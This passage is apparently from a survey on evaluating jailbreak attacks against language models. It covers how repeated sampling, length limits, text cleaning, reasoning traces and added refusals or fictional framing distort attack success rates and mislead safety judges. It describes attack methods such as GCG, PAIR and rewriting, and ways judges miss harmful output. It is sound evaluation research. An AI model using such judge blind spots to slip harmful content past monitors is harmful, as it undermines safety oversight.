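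An informal manual review put the figure at about 42%. Repeated asking therefore does seem to have drawn harmful help from a model that had refused everything the first time, but the classifier's figure was nearly twice as high. Some responses were also incoherent text containing words from the request, which keyword matching can count as a success.

The prompted judge's 50% is hard to interpret without the manual review. If errors were independent and evenly spread, a false-positive rate of 0.7% per response would produce the same 50% with no harmful responses. The manual review makes that explanation unlikely, and its results matched the judge's on most of the cases the judge had counted as successes. But the review used one author's subjective criteria, so its estimate of 42% is rough.

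### Which response counts

Judging every response to a request and counting any success gives the judge *K* chances to make a false positive. If a separate scoring model picks one response for the judge, as one did for the classifier in the Nguyen study, the judge can err only once, but that response may be especially likely to mislead it.

A separate scorer doesn't necessarily change the ASR much. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using a scorer's choice instead of the judge's own lowered it only modestly. The scorer and the judge had been trained in the same way on different samples of similar data, so they probably made many of the same errors.

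An attack can also generate more responses than it submits for scoring. In the main study by Nguyen and colleagues, the rewriting attack, which rewords a request over several rounds, generated up to 25 responses per request, but the final choice was among only the last response from each of five searches. PAIR, which uses a second model to refine the prompt, generated up to nine responses and chose among three. Calling the rewriting attack "best of 25" would therefore misdescribe how it was scored.

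### Comparisons with unequal numbers of tries

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna by changing how many tries each received. The attack success rates come from the prompted judge.

| Attack | Original set-up | ASR | Revised set-up | ASR |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Rewriting | Five searches of up to five rounds | 64% | One search of up to five rounds | 16% |
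| DeepInception | One response | 32% | Five responses | 66% |

Rewriting led DeepInception by 32 points in the original set-up and trailed it by 50 in the revised one. The revision gave both attacks five responses, but it also cut the number of searches from five to one, so the reversal can't be attributed to the number of responses alone. A single search has one starting point and each rewording builds on the previous one, so it may never reach prompts that another search would have found. Rewriting also makes extra calls to the model to reword and check its prompts, which a limit on responses doesn't equalise. The researchers ran each set-up once on 50 requests, so some of the change may also be due to chance.

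DeepInception's rise fits the caution about averages. If all 50 requests had the same 32% chance per response, five independent responses would raise the rate to 85%. The measured rate was lower, at 66%, as one would expect if some requests were much harder than others.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a much larger imbalance in a published comparison by Huang and colleagues, whose attack leaves the request unchanged and varies only the sampling settings. Huang and colleagues generated eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked one for the judge. They compared this with GCG, the attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. GCG got a single response, generated from its final string. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported ASRs of 89% for their own attack and 31% for GCG.

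An attack with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so a comparison that gives GCG fewer tries is weak evidence of which attack is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving GCG 392 tries, one with each of 392 strings from its 500 optimisation steps. They don't report running that comparison, so it is unknown which attack would succeed more often.

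They also tested how much repetition alone can raise ASR. On 160 requests from another benchmark, they sampled Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times per request at temperature 2 and got an ASR of 83%. The best jailbreak in the original benchmark had reached 88% on the same model, with a different judge. They conclude that a new jailbreak scored by its best response should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

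That baseline is fair, but 83% probably overstates how much harmful help the model gave. Text at temperature 2 is often incoherent, and the classifier from Huang and colleagues judged the responses. That classifier reported 80% where the manual review by Nguyen and colleagues found about 42%. Some of the 160 requests also weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. In the original benchmark, 31% of the requests succeeded on this model with one response and no jailbreak. The same errors would raise the score of a new jailbreak tested with the same judge and requests, which is another reason to measure the baseline under identical conditions.

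### Randomness that remains at fixed settings

Greedy selection often produces different text when repeated, although it should produce the same text every time. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on which requests the software processes together. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is selected, and the model then generates every later token from different text. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this with top-k set to 1, which should be identical to greedy selection. One response said that a technique could influence people's "behavior", and a repeat said "thoughts and behaviors".

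Processing requests in batches can make this much worse. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for jailbreak research, compared greedy responses generated in batches with responses generated one at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard batch function in a popular library reproduced all 256 tokens of the response generated alone only 19% of the time. The differences were larger than rounding would explain. A corrected function raised the match to 71%. But on Phi-3-mini, one of the six models tested, the corrected function's responses diverged slightly sooner than the standard function's.

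Responses can differ in wording and still get the same verdict, so the effect on the attack success rate (ASR) is smaller than the effect on the text. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured this by rerunning seven unmodified models four times each, with the requests in a different order. They used greedy decoding throughout and tested 472 requests in three versions, one plain and two with jailbreaks, which gave 84 comparisons with the first runs. Up to 12.5% of requests changed label, but the ASR never moved by more than 2.75 percentage points.

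The ASR changed less because most label changes cancelled out. In one rerun of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 17 responses changed from safe to harmful and 19 from harmful to safe, so 36 labels changed but the ASR fell by only 0.4 points. Four of the 84 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, about the number expected by chance.

The 2.75-point figure is for one judge, Llama Guard 3. With HarmBench's classifier, the largest change was 3.39 points. An eighth model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, changed by 3.60 points under Llama Guard 3. All four of its reruns scored lower than its first run, which suggests that the first run was unusually high and would have been a misleading baseline on its own.

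Some label changes come from the judge rather than the model. In Larsen's study, 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model, received different labels across five seeds at temperature 0. For Qwen 2.5, 81 requests changed labels, and Larsen attributes at least nine of these changes to the judge alone.

A difference of two or three points between two greedy runs of a few hundred requests may therefore be noise. Researchers who measure the effect of post-processing by re-scoring saved outputs avoid the part of this noise that comes from generating new responses.

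## Cutting responses short

A harmful answer often begins with harmless text. If the response is cut before the harmful part, even a perfect judge will label it harmless, and the attack success rate (ASR, here the share of responses that the judge counts as successes) falls. The same cut can raise the ASR under keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains no refusal phrase, because a shorter text is less likely to contain one.

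### The two limits

The generation limit shortens the response itself, while the judge input limit shortens only the copy the judge receives. In either case, a judge that labels a cut-off answer harmless may well be correct about the part it received.

A generation limit does not normally make a model more concise, because the limit is not part of the model's input. With greedy decoding, the response under a 256-token limit is the first 256 tokens of the response under a 4,096-token limit, apart from small numerical differences. A researcher who saves long responses can therefore reproduce the effect of any lower limit by truncating them.

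Generation limits are measured in tokens, while judge input limits are sometimes measured in characters. 4,000 characters of English is roughly 1,000 tokens. Chinese needs far fewer characters than English for the same content, so a character limit cuts more from an English answer than from an equivalent Chinese one.

*AdversariaLLM* found that some widely used model software trims long texts inconsistently because its settings give the wrong maximum length. A judge that runs on such software may therefore have an unintended input limit.

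Responses can also lose text from the beginning. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) compared full responses with responses that lacked their first few tokens. On medical questions, the safety score from a prompted judge fell from 0.99 to 0.96, and the number of responses that seemed less safe than the original model's rose from 3 to 24. The model also continued generating from the trimmed text, so some of this change may come from what it wrote next.

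### What each judge concludes

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a classifier that checks responses while the model is still writing them, defines the onset as the first character of the earliest passage that makes a response unsafe. A response cut off before the onset is harmless. A refusal at the start does not make the response safe, and once the classifier has flagged a response, later text does not reverse the verdict.

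The table applies this rule to the biscuit tin request, assuming that the cut comes before the response changes course and that any introduction or reasoning contains neither refusal phrases nor useful advice. The "accurate judge" is hypothetical and always correctly labels the text it receives.

| Response | Keyword matching, cut text | Keyword matching, full text | Accurate judge, cut text | Accurate judge, full text |
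|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, then explains the method | Failure | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Agrees to help, then refuses | Success | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Long introduction, then the method | Success | Success | Failure | Success |
| Long reasoning, then the method | Success | Success | Failure | Success |
| Long reasoning, then a refusal | Success | Failure | Failure | Failure |

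Cutting a response short cannot add a refusal phrase, so under keyword matching a lower length limit can only raise the ASR or leave it unchanged. Cutting also cannot add harmful advice, so with an accurate judge the ASR can only fall or stay the same. Real classifiers and prompted judges make mistakes on partial text, so their ASR can move in either direction.

Some responses begin with a refusal and then comply, such as "I can't help with that, but people usually wrap the lid in a tea towel." Keyword matching counts this as a refusal wherever the response is cut, because the refusal phrase comes first. A classifier or prompted judge needs the second half of the sentence to detect the compliance, and even then it may give too much weight to the opening. Mazeika and colleagues included such responses in an entry test for classifiers, along with random harmless paragraphs and answers to unrelated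 harmful requests. Many classifiers from earlier work did poorly.

Some responses begin by complying and then refuse. For example, the model writes "Certainly! Here is how to open the tin quietly", and then declines. If the response is cut off before the refusal, keyword matching counts it as a success. A classifier may do the same, since many harmful answers begin this way, but a prompted judge that rates specificity should find nothing specific. If the model instead gives the advice about the tea towel before declining, a prompted judge whose first criterion is whether the model refused may still give the response zero. Cutting off the late refusal would make that judge's verdict more accurate.

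Harmful content rarely comes in the first few words of a response, so a short length limit can remove it. *Kelp* (2025) used a language model to find the first harmful word in each of a set of responses, and it was among the first ten words in only 1.25% of them. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark that includes responses with a long, safe opening, such as background information or disclaimers, followed by unsafe content. If the limit keeps only the opening, a classifier or prompted judge should label it harmless. Keyword matching counts a success whether or not the unsafe part is removed, unless the opening happens to contain a listed refusal phrase, as in "I cannot stress enough how important it is to be careful".

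A reasoning model may reach the generation limit before it begins its answer. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which 95.7% of responses from Phi-4-reasoning-plus initially hit the limit in a test of whether models give in to users who insist on a false claim. The figure was 8.1% after the researchers raised the limit to 24,287 tokens. In a test of harmful requests, keyword matching would usually count an unfinished response like this as a success, because it contains no final refusal. A prompted judge would probably find no usable answer. A classifier might flag the reasoning itself if it discusses the harmful method in detail.

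### HarmBench's 30% figure

In the best-known measurement of this effect, Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2024 that the number of generated tokens could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%. Earlier studies had not standardized this number, so the researchers concluded that comparisons between papers were "effectively meaningless". They set HarmBench's generation limit at 512 tokens so that the ASR would stabilize by that point.

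They measured the 30% with substring matching, a form of keyword matching used in earlier studies. They also introduced their own classifier, whose results depend less on the number of tokens. The 30% figure is therefore evidence about keyword matching, and it is part of their argument for abandoning that method.

*LIAR* (2024), a study of an automated attack, also found higher ASRs with shorter outputs when it varied the length around a default of 32 tokens. The paper attributes this to shorter outputs being slightly less likely to contain one of the listed phrases. This is the direction expected from the table.

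Later papers tend not to mention that this effect was measured with substring matching. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) states that generation length alone moves ASRs by up to 30 points, and Beyer and colleagues cite HarmBench as showing that length affects the ASR. With an accurate classifier, a shorter limit would lower the ASR rather than raise it. A reader of either paper could easily assume that a classifier's ASR would move by the same 30 points and in the same direction as with substring matching.

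### Partial responses and better judges

No published study seems to have cut the same saved responses to harmful requests at several points and reported the ASR from a classifier or prompted judge at each point. The size of the effect with these judges is therefore unknown, although several studies have measured something close to it.

The closest study, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), gave five fine-tuned classifiers between 0% and 100% of each response, in steps of 10%. It measured how well each classifier's scores separated unsafe cases from safe ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation. With the first 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-response result. For four of the five, most of the improvement up to that point came from the first 10%. Llama Guard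 depended most on the response; its area rose from about 0.78 with 30% of the text to 0.885 with all of it.

These results suggest that classifiers can often recognise a harmful response from its opening, but they don't show that cutting responses short would leave the ASR unchanged. The measure describes how well a classifier ranks responses, while the ASR depends on how many score above a fixed threshold. Llama Guard flagged almost every case when it was given no response text and the threshold chosen for complete responses. A classifier can therefore flag too many responses when it sees too little text, whereas an accurate judge would flag fewer.

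Unlike cutting every response to 30% of its length, a token limit shortens only the responses that exceed it. A 512-token limit leaves a 200-token answer whole and removes three quarters of a 2,048-token answer. The limit's effect on measured harmfulness depends on how many responses exceed it and where their harmful content begins.

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) found that classifiers trained on complete responses became less accurate on partial ones. The paper's own detector, trained for partial text, caught about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. Most judges in jailbreak studies receive no such training, so they would probably catch fewer harmful responses this early.

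Prompted judges may not reliably detect that a response has been cut off. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared scores for 35 cut-off and 365 complete responses from an AI dental hygiene coach. All five judges scored the cut-off responses lower for following instructions, by 0.171 to 0.684. But GPT-6.1 Sol scored them slightly higher for completeness, at 0.807 against 0.781 for the complete responses. The two groups contained different responses, so the scores also reflect differences in content, but a judge that reliably detected missing text would be unlikely to rate the cut-off group as more complete.

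Researchers can tell a judge how to treat cut-off text. Many of the responses in *JailbreakBench*'s set for comparing judges stop mid-sentence at a 150-token limit. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) used this set and instructed one judge, which checked whether responses had real content, to accept an answer that was substantive before it broke off. An opening such as "Sure, here is a tutorial" with nothing after it still did not count, even if it looked cut off. This instruction keeps the judge from penalising an unfinished sentence, but the judge still has to guess whether the missing part would have been harmful.

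Bin Safi rewrote harmful requests in other scripts, such as Arabic in Latin letters, and stopped most responses at 96 tokens. A prompted judge found specific harmful content in 1.0% of 12,000 responses, and in at most 4.5% for any combination of model and rewritten script. The short limit could have hidden harmful content that came later, so Bin Safi also ran a smaller test with 750 responses of up to 256 tokens. It found specific harm in 1.5% overall and in at most 4.0% for any combination. The two tests used different sets of responses, so they do not isolate the effect of length. Most responses to rewritten requests were also off topic, and a longer off-topic answer is unlikely to become harmful.

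*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), a study outside safety, scored the first 40, 128 and 256 tokens of the same greedy outputs for correctness. Every verdict was the same at 40 tokens as at 256, for five models on five sets of questions. In one test of Gemma 4, the 40-token limit cut off 248 of 348 outputs, but the number of correct answers was 84 at all three lengths. The missing experiment is the same test on harmful requests. It might give a very different result, since harmful instructions often take longer to write than a factual answer.

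### Which responses reach the limit

Refusals tend to be short, so a generation limit mostly cuts off responses that comply. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* used a prompted judge to compare nine models' cut-off and complete responses to harmful requests. For every model, the judge labelled cut-off responses unsafe more often than complete ones, by 8 to 44 percentage points.

The share of cut-off responses also varied widely, from 0.9% for Mistral-Nemo to 14.0% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 22.9% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B's share was high because, under some jailbreaks, the model produced endless strings of stacked accent marks, so a higher limit would only have added more of them.

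To estimate how much cutting responses short could affect the score, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* multiplies the share of cut-off responses by the gap in score between cut-off and complete responses. The result is about 10 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B (0.229 × 0.44) and below 4 points for each of the other eight models. This product measures how far the score would move if the researchers dropped the cut-off responses. The paper calls it a worst case, but the error could be larger, up to the full share of cut-off responses, if cutting changed many verdicts in the same direction.

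The calculation shows that dropping cut-off responses is a poor solution, because it would lower Qwen3-30B-A3B's measured share of unsafe responses by about 10 points. *TAF-MED* (2026), a test of medical safety over several turns, handles them more carefully. It records why each response stopped, keeps the cut-off responses in the main analysis, and repeats the analysis without them to see whether the results or the ranking of the models change.

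### Uneven cutting

A limit can distort a comparison even if it cuts only a small share of responses. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, which tested how the language of a request affects refusals. They split each harmful request into an instruction (such as "Write a script") and a harmful task, then put each part in English, Chinese or Spanish, giving nine versions of each request. They analysed the results for 190 requests.

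A generation limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10.0% of responses. This share varied by 6.8 percentage points across the nine versions, and the mixed-language versions were among those affected. The researchers then raised the limit to 4,096 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the new limit in 0.8% of responses (0.4% to 1.9% depending on the version), and the differences between versions were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). None of DeepSeek's responses reached it.

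To see why the unevenness matters, let *c* be the share of responses that the limit cuts off, and let *h* be the share of those whose verdict changes from harmful to harmless, minus the share that changes the other way. The limit then lowers the ASR by *c* × *h*. For versions A and B of a request,

$$\text{false gap} = c_B h_B - c_A h_A$$

Suppose half of the cut-off responses change from harmful to harmless in both versions, so *h* is 0.5. If the limit cuts off 10% of responses in each version, both ASRs fall by 5 points and the difference between them does not change. If it cuts off 6.6% in version A and 13.4% in version B, the ASRs fall by 3.3 and 6.7 points. B would then appear 3.4 points safer than A, even if the model's full answers were equally harmful in both.

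That false gap is close to the size of the effects under study. In the main comparisons by Zhou and colleagues, moving the foreign language from one part of the request to the other changed the rate of unsafe answers by 0 to 5.9 points. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, because the figures on cutting do not show how many verdicts changed. But a false gap of this size could have hidden a real effect or created an apparent one.

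Equal shares do not guarantee a fair comparison, because *h* may also differ. One version might lead the model to give the method before the warnings, while another leads it to give the warnings first. The same limit would then remove warnings from one set of answers and the method from the other.

Zhou and colleagues also changed the judge input limit. The judges received at most 4,000 characters of each response in the pilot study and the complete text in the main study. The pilot's limit would have removed about three quarters of an English answer of 4,096 tokens. A test with a high generation limit and a low judge input limit can therefore produce long answers but leave most of their text unjudged.

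### DeepSeek-R1 at three lengths

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking*, tested a reasoning model with generation limits of 256, 512 and about 8,000 tokens. They made the model begin each response with explicit reasoning and scored the results from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest), using a judge from their own company, HydroX AI. Their prompts came from a collection of more than 100,000 covering many types of attack.

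Shorter outputs had lower safety scores overall, but the effect of length depended on the attack. Scores rose with length for ArtPrompt, which hides a word in a picture made of text characters, and for a group of attacks labelled "Developer". Scores fell for ciphers and multilingual attacks as outputs grew beyond 512 tokens. Li and colleagues suggest that longer outputs let the model correct itself or add disclaimers against some attacks, but give other attacks more time to take effect.

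Missing text could more simply explain at least part of this pattern. A 256-token output from a reasoning model probably ends before the answer begins, so the judge may have been scoring unfinished reasoning. The same problem affects the study's finding that reasoning made up a smaller share of longer outputs. The same 200 tokens of reasoning make up 78% of a 256-token output but 20% of a 1,000-token output.

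The study reports trends in safety scores instead of attack success rates, and it doesn't compare its judge with human labels. It also sampled at temperature 0.6, so the outputs at different length limits may have differed in more than length. The results are a reason to check the effect of length separately for each attack, but they can't show whether longer answers made the model less safe or only let the judge see more of what the model would have written anyway.

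### How much of the response to judge

Papers from 2026 still use very different generation limits. Bin Safi's main test stopped responses at 96 tokens, Zhou and colleagues allowed 4,096, and *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* allowed 24,287 for one reasoning model. A long limit matters less for a model that gives brief answers, so the share of responses that reach the limit is more informative than the limit itself.

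Beyer and colleagues see arguments both for fixing the number of tokens the model generates and for fixing the number the judge receives, but they prefer to judge the complete response, up to the marker that ends the model's turn. They consider this the most realistic test because chatbot users usually receive the whole answer.

A fixed generation limit takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, which is why it suited HarmBench, but the same limit affects models differently. If one model reasons for 3,000 tokens before giving harmful advice and another gives the same advice immediately, a 512-token limit would remove the advice only from the first model's response. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same number of tokens can contain different amounts of text.

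Unlike a generation limit, a judge input limit can be undone, because researchers still have the complete response and can score it again with a higher limit. An input limit may also be necessary if the judge can only process short texts. It is still a poor default, because it hides harmful content that the model produced.

Judging complete responses has drawbacks too. *TRACE* (2026) studied detectors that check a response repeatedly as the model writes it. A longer response gives such a detector more chances to catch harm but also to raise a false alarm. On one dataset, most false positives from both detectors it compared came from the longest fifth of the safe responses. A judge that reads each response once does not accumulate errors in the same way, but researchers would still need to check its accuracy on long texts.

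Some limit on response length is also unavoidable, because a model stuck in a loop may never produce an end marker. The full-response approach therefore means setting the limit high enough that few responses reach it, and reporting how many do in each condition. This approach has the strongest case of the three because it is closest to what users receive and leaves the least text unjudged.

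## Cleaning the text and choosing which part is judged

Even a complete response usually needs some cleaning before a judge scores it. The saved text may contain control markers, odd spacing or formatting symbols, and a reasoning model's output also includes a reasoning trace. Small character differences mostly affect keyword matching, while disclaimers and reasoning traces can change any judge's verdict.

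### How one apostrophe can defeat a keyword list

Computers store the straight apostrophe (') and the curly apostrophe (’) as different characters. If a model refuses with "I can’t help", using the curly apostrophe, and the list of refusal phrases has only the straight version, a plain text search finds no match. Keyword matching then counts the refusal as a successful attack, unless the response contains another listed phrase.

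If 30 of 100 requests receive this refusal, the mismatch adds 30 points to the ASR over requests. A second model that refuses in the same words but with straight apostrophes would look 30 points safer.

Normalization prevents such errors by rewriting trivial variants of a text into one form. The table shows how small changes to "I can't help" cause a plain search for that phrase to miss it, and which step restores the match.

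| Change to the refusal | Step that restores the match |
|---|---|
| Curly apostrophe | Replace curly apostrophes with straight ones |
| Capital letters ("I CAN'T HELP") | Convert text and list to lower case |
| Two spaces or a line break between words | Reduce every run of whitespace to one space |
| Bold type in markdown (`I **can't** help`) | Remove formatting symbols |
| Full-width letters, common in East Asian text | Apply Unicode normalization |

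The list must be cleaned the same way as the response. If the code converts only the response to lower case, "I can't help" on the list will never match because its "I" is a capital. Unicode normalization replaces different encodings of a character with a single one. Its NFKC form converts full-width letters and non-breaking spaces into ordinary ones but leaves curly apostrophes unchanged, so they still won't match straight ones.

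Some evaluation software accounts for some of these formatting differences. garak, a framework for testing language models, ignores letter case by default when it searches for refusal phrases. The refusal patterns in avise, another evaluation package, also allow any amount of whitespace between words, but they spell "can't" with a straight apostrophe, so a curly one would not match unless an earlier step replaced it. Benchmark developers do not seem to have documented an ASR distorted in this way, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown.

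The choice of refusal phrases can matter as much as the characters in them. The list in *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) includes "I can't provide" and "I can't assist" but not "I can't help", so it would miss this refusal with either apostrophe. It also includes "It is not", so a response beginning "It is not hard, just wrap the lid in a tea towel" would count as a refusal. The researchers did remove "As an AI" from the list because helpful answers often begin that way too.

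Keyword searches can also match parts of words. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes this flaw in its own harm score, which counts words associated with harm instead of refusal phrases. Its search for "harm" also matches "harmless", and its search for "drug" matches "drugstore". A refusal that contained "harmful", "illegal" and "address" scored 30, while a dangerous answer with none of the listed words would score 0. The score could therefore fall after a successful attack, as harmful answers replaced refusals, and normalizing the text would not fix this.

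Cleaning can also remove content. Stripping asterisks from markdown is harmless, but some cleaning code deletes whole code blocks. If the harmful part of an answer is a computer program, the judge then receives only the commentary around it.

### The 28% whitespace figure

Beyer and colleagues and *AdversariaLLM* both report a much larger effect, of up to 28%, from whitespace and related details. This effect comes from how the software optimizes attacks, not from cleaning outputs.

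GCG builds its attack string by searching over sequences of tokens, but hosted models accept only text, which their software splits into tokens again. Characters at the edge of the attack string may then merge with neighbouring text into a different token, so some sequences that GCG finds cannot be produced from any text. Older software checked the attack string on its own and missed these merges. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation, which caught 2% more unreachable sequences overall and up to 15% in some cases.

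This correction, together with others, including to whitespace and end-of-turn markers, raised GCG's attack success rate on Llama-2-7B by up to 28%. Because the corrections changed the prompts and therefore the model's responses, re-scoring saved responses with different whitespace would not reproduce the effect.

### The answer, the reasoning trace or both

Whether the judged text includes the reasoning trace matters much more. Suppose a model reasons that a tea towel would muffle the biscuit tin, decides that it shouldn't help a thief, and answers "I can't help with that." An accurate judge would label the answer harmless and the trace harmful. If the judge received both as one text, its label would depend on its instructions.

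Judging only the answer makes sense for a chatbot that hides its reasoning trace from the user. If a service displays the trace, stores it or passes it to other software, the trace can expose harmful details even when the answer is a refusal, so a test should cover both the trace and the answer. Judging the trace alone suits research on whether a monitor could detect harmful plans before the model answers.

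Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, judged only the final answer, which they separated from the trace using the control markers in the output. They then collected votes from four classifiers. Where they needed a yes-or-no label, they counted an answer as a refusal if at least three classifiers labelled it one, so a tie counted as compliance. If software deletes the control markers before separating the two parts, the judge may receive the trace as part of the answer.

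Removing the trace from the judge's input is different from turning off the model's reasoning, which can change what the model writes. Ri and colleagues compared the same models with and without reasoning, and the usual outcome changed between refusal and compliance for 3% to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the set of requests.

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) scored the trace and the answer of each output separately. Two prompted judges rated each part from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, such as preventing physical harm. A part counted as unsafe if its highest average rating was at least 4. The table shows the results for three models on two sets of about 2,000 requests each, with the second set drawn from different sources than the first.

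| Model | Set of requests | Unsafe traces | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | First | 551 | 587 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Second | 336 | 425 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | First | 354 | 360 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Second | 598 | 632 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | First | 237 | 212 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Second | 322 | 314 |

The numbers of unsafe reasoning traces and unsafe answers are often close, and in four of the six comparisons the answers were unsafe more often. But the unsafe traces and answers may come from different requests. Li, Hou and colleagues call an unsafe trace with a safe answer a "leak" and the reverse an "escape". In one escape, a model reasoned harmlessly about recipes in a video game and then gave instructions for real weapons.

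In the first row, unsafe answers outnumber unsafe traces by 36, so there were 36 more escapes than leaks. If a tester counted a request as a success when either part was unsafe, the total would be between 587 and 1,138, or about 29% to 57% of requests, depending on how often both parts were unsafe. Judging only the answers in the same outputs gives 29%.

The main finding of *Chain of Risk* is that traces were more harmful than answers on average for all fifteen models tested, with 41,000 requests per model. The largest average gap was only 0.028 points on the five-point scale, partly because most responses were harmless under most principles. This finding doesn't imply that judging traces always produces a higher ASR, as the table shows.

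The choice of which part to judge can matter more when researchers test a defence. Li, Hou and colleagues altered the models' internal activations to make the models safer. For MiMo on the first set of requests, unsafe traces fell by 77% but unsafe answers fell by 24%. The defence therefore looks about three times as effective if the judge receives the traces than if it receives the answers.

Judges also label traces less accurately. In *TRACE*, a safety benchmark for reasoning models, 14 of 18 classifiers did best on requests, next best on final answers and worst on traces. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labelled individual sentences in 1,018 traces that earlier researchers had classed as at least partly harmful, and found that about 31% of the sentences were neutral or favoured safety. The paper cites earlier work in which established classifiers lost up to 20 points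 of F1, a combined measure of precision and the share of harmful cases caught, when applied to traces.

Joining a long harmless reasoning trace to a harmful answer may hide the harm. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar by adding long harmless passages to responses. The WildGuard classifier went from missing 2% of harmful responses to missing all of them. HarmBench's classifier went from missing 12% to missing 24%, and missed 94% when the added passage was much longer. These passages were not reasoning traces, but the results are a good reason to judge the trace and the answer separately.

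### Judges' reactions to refusals and disclaimers

A judge should give the same verdict on harmful advice whether or not a polite sentence comes before it. Gao and *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding fixed text to otherwise unchanged harmful responses. The table shows how often an added refusal changed a correct "harmful" verdict to "harmless". The first four rows come from Gao and the rest from *Style Over Substance*.

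| Judge | Verdicts changed |
|---|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 1.7% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% |

The highest figures come from very small samples. Qwen2.5-3B had correctly flagged only 16 harmful responses before the change, and Qwen2.5-7B only 47. Gao also tried presenting the responses as harmless, for example as educational or fictional. At least one of four additions changed 57% to 100% of the prompted judges' correct verdicts, but only 3.4% of the classifier's. Two annotators checked 80 responses whose labels had changed and, after resolving disagreements, found that all were still harmful. The refusal had misled one annotator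 in two cases.

Those prompted judges were small open models, and most of the newer judges were much less sensitive. The two studies also used different responses and wording, and the refusal in *Style Over Substance* included a hypothetical framing, so the table can't isolate the effect of the judge. DeepSeek-Chat's 3.5% may be noise, because its verdict varied on 4.8% of responses when it scored each one three times.

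Even so, GPT-4o-mini's verdict changed from harmful to harmless on 58 of 300 harmful responses and the other way on 2, which lowered the share flagged by about 19 points. The changes affected 39% of Vicuna's correctly flagged responses but 8% of GPT-4's. A model that often opens with a refusal could therefore look safer than another model under the same judge.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 19.9% of verdicts changed under general instructions, even though these warned that a refusal followed by harmful details was unsafe. Shorter instructions to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to look only for harmful content, reduced that share to 1.7%.

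*Style Over Substance* describes a keyword judge that labels a response safe if it contains any listed refusal phrase, but the reported results don't fit that description. Adding "I'm sorry" to harmful responses should have made the judge label them all safe, but it changed none of the labels. Adding an opening that promised information should have left the labels on existing refusals unchanged, but it changed all 287. Undocumented processing may explain these results, but they are not useful evidence about keyword matching.

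Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found in *Safer or Luckier?* that apologies shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%, the best-known figure for this effect. They showed each of 11 prompted judges two almost identical responses, one with an added apology, and asked which was safer. The correct answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the response with the apology. Command R tended to choose the one without it, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

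These judges compared pairs of responses instead of labeling each one, so the 98% does not measure a change in ASR. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared responses from two different models and added the apology to one model's responses. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. An apology affects the judge's choice most when nothing else distinguishes the responses.

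### Style and fictional framing

Eiras and colleagues also tested whether a response's style affects classifiers. They took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news or stories. People who labelled the rewritten versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels.

Bullet points raised the accuracy of all four classifiers by one or two points, but stories made HarmBench's classifier miss more harmful responses. Its miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, while its false-positive rate fell from 22% to 14%. Those error rates imply that its ASR over the 100 responses fell from 55% to 39%, even though the number of harmful responses stayed at 50. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly less harm in stories but flagged more harmless responses. Because there were only 50 harmful responses, the 24-point increase in the HarmBench classifier's miss rate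 represents 12 responses.

Rewriting a response changes it more than cleaning does. Many jailbreaks produce stories without any rewriting, and a judge can fail to recognise compliance in them. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) compared several judge models' verdicts with reference labels. In one set, Llama-70B recognised 92 of 152 compliant responses, but only 2 of the 26 that came from fictional requests, while gpt-oss-20b recognised all 26. An ASR based on Llama-70B's verdicts would therefore make fictional jailbreaks look almost harmless.

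### Removing disclaimers and refusals

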